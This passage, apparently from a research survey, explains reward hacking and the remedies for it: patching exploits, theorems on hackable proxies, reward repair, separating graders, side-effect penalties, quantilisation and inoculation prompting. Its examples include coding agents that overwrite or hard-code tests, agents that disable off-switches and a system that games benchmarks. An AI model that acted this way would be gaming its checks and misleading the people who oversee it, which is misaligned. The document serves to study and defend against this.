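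These averages hide differences between problems, since a model may solve one problem every time and another never. They still show why a penalty can be made to work by either a more accurate detector, which lowers the solve rate that honest work needs, or easier problems, which raise the solve rate it achieves. Both conditions were favourable in Countdown-Code, where the detector made no mistakes and the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles.

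The successful penalties also left the model with few or no other exploits to switch to. In Countdown-Code the penalty covered every exploit. In the run_tests task the researchers had left one loophole open and, as in Wu and Tang's experiments, the model had no visible tests to hard-code. Once the penalty removed the gain from the known exploit, the main remaining way to earn reward was to do the task honestly. A direct test of displacement would leave two loopholes open, penalise one of them, and measure performance on the true objective with both closed. Neither project ran that experiment, and designers of larger environments usually don't know how many loopholes they have left open.

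## Whether repeated repair can be completed

Developers who don't know how many exploits an environment contains usually close each one as they find it, as the Qwen team did, and they can't tell in advance whether they will ever finish.

### Counting the rounds

Suppose an environment contains n exploits, each round of repair closes k of them, and no new ones appear. Repair then takes n/k rounds, rounded up. With 40 exploits and 5 closed per round, it takes 8 rounds. The agent may switch to another exploit after each of the first seven rounds, but each round leaves it five fewer to choose from.

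Now suppose the agent also becomes more capable, which puts g new exploits within its reach after each round. The list shrinks by k − g per round, so with more than one round's work to begin with, it never empties if g is as large as k. These invented figures keep n at 40 and k at 5:

| New exploits after each round | Round in which the list first empties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 36 |
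| 5 | Never: 40 are open before every repair |
| 6 | Never: the list grows by 1 each round |

The list of open exploits may not stay empty after it is cleared. If three new exploits appear per round, the list that empties in round 19 has three entries again before round 20. Assuming a constant k is also optimistic, because exploits get harder to find as they become rarer. If each round instead closed half of the open exploits and three new ones then appeared, the list would settle at about six before each repair.

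Developers don't need to remove every exploit, as long as honest work earns more reward than any that remain. Greater capability can give an agent new exploits that earn more than honest work, but it also increases what the agent earns from honest work, which can make other exploits no longer worth using.

Nobody knows n or g for a real environment. SocioHack's long runs found 12 loopholes in one rule system and 65 in another, and Yudkowsky assumes a domain with too many alternatives for anyone to list. Several theoretical results avoid the counting problem by addressing what an imperfect reward can guarantee.

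### Policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies in pairs. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the average total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

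J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are unhackable over a set of policies if an agent can't increase its proxy reward by switching from one policy in the set to another that does worse at what its designers wanted.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its reward is the sum of the values of those rooms:

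| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Wrongly ranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone ranks above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom rank above kitchen alone |

So an incomplete proxy can be safe in this sense, but whether it is depends on small differences. In the example, leaving out one room does no harm, but leaving out two does.

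The robot in the table has only eight policies. If it can also choose at random, the proxy in the top row is no longer safe. A robot that cleans the attic with 10% probability and never cleans any other room scores 0.1 on average on both measures. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks an almost idle robot above one that reliably cleans a room.

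Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result with a more general argument. A slight change to a policy's probabilities slightly changes both of its scores. At any policy, each score has a direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change will raise one score and lower the other, which gives a wrongly ranked pair of policies. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because those policies can also be changed slightly. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't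 prevent it either.

Each patch to a reward replaces one imperfect proxy with another. By a strict standard, the repair is complete only when the proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Countdown-Code's exact true reward meets that standard, but the coding company has no comparable reward.

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original theorem left out. If each policy is represented as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line.

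When there are only two policies and one is truly better, a proxy that ranks them correctly agrees with the true reward, one that ties them is constant, and one that reverses them is hackable. So every proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward is either constant or hackable. Larger finite sets usually do allow a different proxy that is neither, but the theorem gives no reason to think that patching one exploit after another will find it.

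### What follows for a trained agent

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. For example, the cleaning robot does well despite the wrongly ranked pair if it fully maximises the proxy with values 1, 1 and 0. It then always cleans the attic and the bedroom, so its true reward is at least 2 out of 3.

The definition is also symmetrical. It counts a pair as hackable if one policy has a very high true reward and a low proxy reward, even when training would never produce that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work could ignore pairs whose true values differ only slightly, or weight each pair by how likely it is to arise in training.

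The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee for an imperfect proxy, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular coding agent will still cheat after its tenth patch. The experiments on penalties are better evidence about that.

Developers might settle for a proxy that is nearly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out what this would take for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns in an imperfect simulation, as Karl Sims's swimming creatures did. Ranking errors are again unavoidable over all stochastic policies, unless the simulation and reality agree on the whole ranking or one of them doesn't distinguish between policies at all. But large errors are avoidable if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead. Let δ be the largest error in the simulation's probabilities for what happens next, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. No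 pair of policies will then have the simulation favouring one by more than ε and reality favouring the other by more than ε, as long as

planning horizon < √(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.0001 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the agent can safely plan up to about 100 steps ahead. Making the simulation 100 times more accurate extends this to about 1,000 steps. So repair can be good enough for a given horizon, but an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate simulation.

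### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that is right about everything it includes but omits some of what people value. In their model, the world has L attributes that people want more of, and the proxy rewards a smaller number, J, of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

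If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little without reducing the proxy reward and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does reward. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100.

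Suppose, to add some invented figures, that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no level can fall below 0. Total utility starts at 16. The designers then add one attribute at a time to the proxy:

| Attributes in the proxy | Final level of each | Final level of the others | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue and quality | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
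| Revenue, quality and diversity | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | – | 20 |

Each attribute added to the proxy improves the outcome, and the proxy with three attributes already leaves people better off than they were at the start. But adding diversity to the proxy protects only diversity, not well-being, which falls from 7 to 0 under all three incomplete proxies.

The outcome is much worse if an omitted attribute can fall further. Suppose well-being can drop to −20, and each unit below zero frees one more unit of the shared budget. Optimising the proxy with three attributes then gives a total utility of about −1, or about −29 if well-being can drop to −50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, full optimisation ends below any chosen level of utility if a single omitted attribute can fall far enough, however many attributes the proxy includes.

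Those conditions require trade-offs that worsen as the agent pushes them further, because each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources to produce. The argument is weaker when the attributes don't compete. A coding agent that learns to pass more tests needn't write less readable programs, unless readability takes effort that it could use to pass tests.

### Changing the proxy while the agent works

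The same model also offers a way to make progress with an incomplete proxy. In the example with two rewarded attributes, if the agent raises revenue and quality together and lowers the other two attributes together, total utility climbs from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1. The proxy is therefore useful until utility peaks, which happens when all four levels are 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy should reward the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, these are revenue and quality, which are scarce and take few resources to raise. Small improvements in that proxy then also improve true utility. People can repeat the step until the attributes they would reward next are worth as much as the ones they reward now.

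Repeated repair works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and if it doesn't interfere with their updates. People must also know what matters most at the moment. The agent must be efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only when doing so increases something the proxy rewards. An agent that might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain is so dangerous that, in the worst case, people do best to switch it off immediately.

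Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated updates to the proxy lead to the best possible state if people can also make the agent hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. They acknowledge that holding these attributes constant is hard when the list of them is long and unknown. In either version, people must keep updating the proxy, but it never has to include every attribute at once.

### A bonus that no loop can collect

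A single repair prevents all the exploits in one family, those involving rewards for progress. Designers add these rewards when an agent would otherwise have to find a distant goal by chance.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

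Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally and the bonus is the change in potential.

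Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses an example with four positions whose potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Suppose the bicycle rides from the lowest to the highest and back again:

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 to 6 | +3 | +3 |
| 6 to 9 | +3 | +3 |
| 9 to 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 to 3 | 0 | −3 |
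| 3 to 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Whole loop | +9 | 0 |

Each move also subtracts 1 from the total reward. With the simple bonus, a loop earns 9 − 6 = 3. Riding straight to the goal, which is worth 100, earns 106 in total. An agent that completes 36 loops earns more than that. With the potential-based bonus, every loop loses 6, so the agent does best to ride straight to the goal.

The bonuses also cancel when γ is below 1, if we discount them like any other reward. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do those for every later state. Over a long ride, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the agent started, not on its actions.

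The same policies are therefore best with and without the bonus. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of bonus may change which policy is best.

By contrast, a penalty on circles of 20 to 50 metres would leave larger circles, figures of eight and countless other loops available. The potential-based bonus makes all these loops worthless without anyone having to list them, so one round of repair can close infinitely many exploits.

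But the guarantee covers only exploits that the bonus would have introduced. If the original reward already favours an exploit, the exploit remains the best policy. The coding agent earns a full point for overwriting the tests, and no potential-based bonus can change that. A penalty of this form would not work either, because a penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small bonus of another kind can go wrong. In its example, the proxy equals the true reward except at one intermediate stage, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. An agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can return, so it stays at the intermediate stage instead. If the goal were worth 100 and the wait lasted 100 steps, staying would earn 5 per step, while repeatedly reaching the goal would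 earn about 1.

### Learning corrections from comparisons

When the original reward is itself at fault, designers need information about what they really want. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, obtain it by asking people to compare pairs of rollouts. Their method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the designers' proxy and adds a learned correction g:

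repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour, which need not be very good. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect rollouts from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which rollout in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far, and start again.

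Many corrections would fit the same answers. If people prefer an honest program to one that overwrites the tests, g could raise the reward for the honest program or lower it for the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer the choice by minimising

error in predicting the preferences + λ₁A + λ₂B

A measures how much the correction g changes rewards in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and B measures how much it changes the preferred rollout's reward in the other pairs. Together they favour a correction that leaves the sound parts of the proxy alone and lowers the reward for bad behaviour. The method therefore learns something like a penalty from comparisons, without needing a description of a known exploit.

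In one possible sequence, the coding agent first overwrites the tests, people prefer the reference policy's honest programs, and g lowers the reward for overwriting. The agent then switches to hard-coding, which people see and reject in the next round. In the third round, honest work earns the most reward, and the agent keeps to it. Displacement still happens, but people compare each new misbehaviour with the reference policy's behaviour in the next round, so nobody has to write a detector for it.

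### What holds once the policy stops changing

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round of repair leaves the best policy under the repaired reward unchanged, that policy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. Roughly, if the policy did worse, the comparisons would have favoured the reference policy, and the resulting correction would have changed the policy.

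The theorem guarantees neither that the policy will stop changing nor that the final policy will be free of exploits. Suppose the reference policy solves 40% of problems, while the agent solves 60% and hard-codes the rest. The theorem does not rule this out, because the agent beats the reference policy. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the repaired reward is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the agent's and the reference.

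The proof also needs strong assumptions:

- The training finds the best policy for the repaired reward in every round.
- People compare every rollout that one policy can produce with every rollout that the other can produce.
- Their answers contain no errors and depend on how far each rollout's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.
- The repaired reward agrees with all of these answers.
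- λ₁ and λ₂ shrink towards zero over the rounds.

For a variant that explores more widely, the paper instead proves that the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the total is only about 10 times as large, so the bound on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth of what it was. Repair of this kind may never finish, but the remaining errors matter less and less on average. However, the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers already know, so that only the weights must be learned. It doesn't cover rewards that depend on a feature nobody thought of.

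### Four tests of the method

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the simpler version, without the extra exploration, on four of the tasks that Pan and colleagues had used to study flawed proxies:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Result of optimising it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts low treatment costs first | Worse health for the patient |
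| Controlling cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | Cars that block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands on a sprinkler square | Some tomatoes never get water |

They compared the method with several others, including learning a reward from preferences alone and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. Over three training runs per task, the repaired rewards produced policies that did better than the reference policy on all four tasks. After two corrections, the method was already well ahead of the alternatives on every task except highway driving, where it tied with learning from preferences alone. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

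The two extra terms, A and B, contributed to this. Without them, training was less stable and the final policies were worse. The learned correction sometimes rewarded the reference policy's poor actions because they appeared in rollouts that were better overall.

The researchers simulated the answers to the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. This is a common way to test such methods, but it assumes that whoever compares the rollouts can usually tell which is better. A person might mistake a program with hard-coded outputs for a real solution, and g would then raise the reward for the exploit. The random errors also mean that the experiments don't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect answers.

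To test whether the repairs would last, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies for longer on the final repaired rewards. The policies did as well as before or better on the pandemic and highway tasks, but eventually got worse on the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward had been good enough for the amount of training in the repair rounds, but further optimisation exposed weaknesses that no comparison had yet corrected.

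## Remedies other than a longer list of bans

Reward repair and monitors like the Qwen team's, which gained new patterns during training, correct an exploit only after the agent has used it. Other remedies can cover exploits that nobody has seen yet. They act on different parts of the comparison between honest work and exploits:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Separate grader and hidden tests | Many exploits stop earning reward at once |
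| Penalties on side effects | Anything that disrupts the surroundings earns less |
| Inverse reward design | The agent doubts the reward in unfamiliar situations |
| Approved lists, trusted policies and quantilisation | The agent has fewer strategies to choose from, or favours familiar ones |
| Inoculation prompting | Exploits still earn reward, but the model learns something different from them |

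### Separating the agent from its grader

If the coding company stops the agent from changing its tests and adds hidden ones, it doesn't have to recognise particular exploits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent sees three tests and the separate grader uses those and twenty more. Overwriting the tests no longer helps, and the average reward for hard-coding falls from 0.95 to almost 0. The average reward for honest work may also fall, from 0.6 to 0.5, because some honest programs have bugs that only the hidden tests reveal. But honest work now earns more than either exploit, without a detector or penalty.

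Many graders lack this separation. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack had to follow each benchmark's official procedure, with only the information and actions a model would have in a normal run. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. The most common causes were that the agent and grader shared an environment, and that the grader relied on output the agent could have altered.

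The researchers then had another coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. In almost every case, the original exploit's success rate fell to near zero. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

The four benchmarks that improved most already separated the agent from the grader better and handled the agent's output more strictly. After up to three rounds of search and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and two of the benchmarks had no hackable tasks. Where the agent and grader shared a process, a code patch couldn't separate them, so the designers would have to rebuild the benchmark.

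A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, but a different search might find one. BenchJack also looks for exploits on purpose and can study the grader's code, so its results show whether cheating is possible rather than how often a model in training would cheat. Thaman's hardened environment, where exploits became rare, is better evidence about agents that are simply given a task.

Wang, Li and colleagues turned their findings into a 30-item checklist for designers. It includes keeping reference answers out of the agent's files, copying the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it, and giving the agent no permissions that the task doesn't require. It also includes running an agent that submits only empty answers. If that agent scores above zero on any task, the scoring of that task is faulty.

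Separation can't help if the agent already has the answers. The public release of NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, includes 5,000 questions with their answers alongside the code. Separation also doesn't fix a grader that accepts wrong answers. If a useless program passes the hidden tests, training will reinforce it just as it would if the tests were visible.

### Penalising effects instead of acts

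A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Its designers could forbid breaking vases, then lamps, then windows. Or they could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, however it does so. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write this as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

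The baseline might be the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the current state differs from it, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, looks at what the robot can no longer bring about:

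d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) describes how easily the robot can get from state x to state s. It equals γᴺ if the best route takes N steps, where γ is 1 or slightly less, and 0 if no route exists.

Suppose the room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states if we ignore the robot's position. With γ = 1 and both vases intact, R is 1 for all four states. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so d is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and d is 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the robot has no reason to spare the second.

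Relative reachability has a milder form of the same problem. In a room with many vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking the tenth adds less than a thousandth to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, but designers would then have to do some of the work of specifying what matters.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could earn on goal i from then on if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

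penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

The extra goals don't need to mention vases or anything else the designers value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small simulated world. They think this works because an action that makes many goals harder to achieve will probably also hinder the goal the designers really have in mind.

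### Undoing a rescue to reduce the penalty

Side-effect penalties can create exploits. In one simulation, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the designers measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. So the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

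Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem, because the agent can end up preventing changes that other people would make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would change the world irreversibly, so the agent takes it off the belt.

Turner and colleagues tested several penalties in five small grid worlds. The table shows which unwanted behaviour remained. "Damage" covers two worlds, in which the agent could push a crate into a corner or bump into a person.

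| Penalty | Damage | Disabled off-switch | Undone rescue | Interference with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change from the starting state | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change from never having acted | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lost ability only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | No | No | No | No |

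The agent without a penalty never undid its rescue or interfered with others. These penalties stopped the damage but gave the agent a reason to do something else unwanted. This example shows a penalty causing misbehaviour more clearly than most of the stories in the catalogues do, because the comparison includes an agent with no penalty.

The successful version compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase. It also penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

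A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment can still miss side effects. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing for a moment will crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the penalty ignores the spill. The penalty also misses delayed effects unless the agent predicts them. An agent using a simpler version of attainable utility preservation, which didn't look ahead, still disabled the off-switch.

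The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In these simulations, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing else afterwards. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and when λ was above 1 the agent never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the agent operates, with guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a method still depends on someone recognising those outcomes.

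Side-effect penalties are better suited to a robot that might break things than to a coding agent that cheats. A program with hard-coded outputs changes almost nothing outside its own file, so the penalty would leave its reward close to 0.95.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An agent usually treats its reward as a definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the agent should instead treat the reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and consider where the designer expected to use that reward.

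In one example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She thinks only of grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives through it. But in a world without lava, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one Alice wrote, so leaving lava out is no evidence that she considers it harmless.

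Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They describe a route by its features φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a reward by weights w on those features. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training world under Alice's stated reward. The probability that w is what she really wants is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

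P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward she could have stated, so w gains support if her reward serves it better than the alternatives would have. If the training world contained no lava, the calculation can't distinguish between possible weights on lava.

The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes 8 steps. These illustrative figures compare three possible values for lava:

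| True value of a lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 4.3 | 2 |
| Worst of the three | −4 | 2 |

A robot that considers the worst case takes the detour around the lava, although nobody told it that lava was dangerous, whereas one that averaged over its uncertainty would still take the short route.

In simulations, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one later registered lava as the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified. Results were worse when the robot relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the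 target.

A cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask its designer about such cases. Their method also requires a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and its inference involves solving planning problems, which is slow in complex worlds.

Inverse reward design depends on the assumption that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment, which may fail for the coding agent. The agent could overwrite the tests during training, and the reward favoured doing so. The inference would then treat overwriting as evidence of what the company wants. The method addresses exploits that appear in new situations rather than flaws that the reward already had in training.

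### Approved lists and trusted policies

Yudkowsky ends his Arbital article on the nearest unblocked strategy by recommending that AIs work within categories of approved strategies, instead of a growing space of possible strategies with some bad ones removed. An approved list excludes any trick an agent learns that nobody had considered, which a list of bans would allow by default.

Leaving an acceptable action off an approved list makes the agent perform worse instead of letting an exploit through. The agent can reduce this loss by asking a supervisor. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Shun Zhang and colleagues (2018) in which an agent may freely change some features of its environment and chooses when to ask about changing others. An approved category can still contain exploits. A coding agent that may only edit its solution file can't overwrite the tests, but it can hard-code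 the outputs. Yudkowsky's proposal is an argument about design, and he doesn't report a test of it.

Another way to limit the search is to penalise the agent for moving away from a trusted policy, as KL-regularised training does. This made little difference to the number of loopholes found in SocioHack. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues point out that the KL penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, not on whether the new behaviour is good or bad, so a model can still adopt an exploit that requires only a small shift, such as flattering the user.

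A KL penalty large enough to stop the coding agent from switching to the exploit can also stop it from learning to solve hard problems honestly. In the first worked example, the agent began by overwriting in 5% of rollouts and earned an average reward of about 0.64. Switching entirely to overwriting would raise the reward to 1.0, a gain of 0.36. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the switch would be β × log(1/0.05), or 0.30, which is less than the gain. If the agent solves a hard problem honestly in 1 attempt in 1,000, the penalty for learning to solve it every time would be 0.69, more than twice as large, because honest success started out rarer than the exploit. Raising β to 0.15 would make the penalty for switching entirely to overwriting exceed the gain, but it would also raise the penalty for always solving the hard problem to 1.04, more than the maximum reward of 1.

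### Choosing at random from the good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard the agent searches. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as choosing from the top quantile of actions instead of taking the single best one. One way to do this is to rank by expected reward the actions a trusted policy might take, keep the top fraction q and pick from it at random.

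Suppose a trusted policy would write these 1,000 programs for one problem. All the figures are invented.

| Programs | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exploits | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 good honest programs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 400 fair honest programs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 500 poor honest programs | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that always took the highest proxy reward would choose an exploit every time. A quantiliser's results depend on q:

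| Fraction kept | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.64 |
| All programs | 1% | 0.42 |

The top 10% gives the best average here. Sampling from the top 50% makes exploits rarer but also lets in many mediocre programs. If an exploit did serious damage, the company might accept the lower average.

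The agent doesn't have to recognise exploits for this to work. No program can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the average harm can't exceed 1/q times the trusted policy's average harm. The same limit applies to brilliant solutions. If the trusted policy produces a brilliant solution once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 10% will choose it at most once in 1,000.

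Quantilisation also needs a trusted policy that rarely cheats. If 100 of the 1,000 programs were exploits, the top 10% would all be exploits. Long tasks weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilises each of three successive decisions with q = 10% could make a harmful sequence up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy.

### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting tries to change what the model learns from an exploit without changing the exploit's reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If the examples contain programs with hard-coded outputs, the developers add an instruction to each training prompt to write code that works only on the given test, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

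Wichers and colleagues hypothesise that the model then learns to hard-code when someone asks for it, but not otherwise. A simplified calculation suggests how this could work. When a model learns to imitate a choice between hacking and not hacking, each example of hacking pushes it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is its prior probability of hacking. If p is 1% under the ordinary prompt and 80% when the prompt asks for a hack, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.20. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so training changes the model's general habits less.

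The researchers tested the method in four settings:

| Model | What the examples taught | What the added instruction said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Hard-coding outputs | Work only on the given test | More correct programs, fewer hacks |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Such reviews have higher ratings | Best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
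| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user who is always right | The user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic replies | Write a mean reply | Less harassment, slightly more persuasive |

Every training example in the coding experiment was a hack, but with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training, as measured by the visible test and two hidden ones. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse, so simply changing the prompt after training doesn't explain the effect.

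Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases, which fits the calculation above. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model hack before training, but they still protected against hacking. The model may have learned to follow them during training, or the calculation may leave out part of the mechanism.

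The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". A prompt asking for praise made the model praise users less but mostly failed to make it agree less with wrong answers, although the training examples had taught both. Inoculation therefore shares a weakness with a list of bans, because developers have to know which behaviour to name, and inoculating against one exploit may not protect against another.

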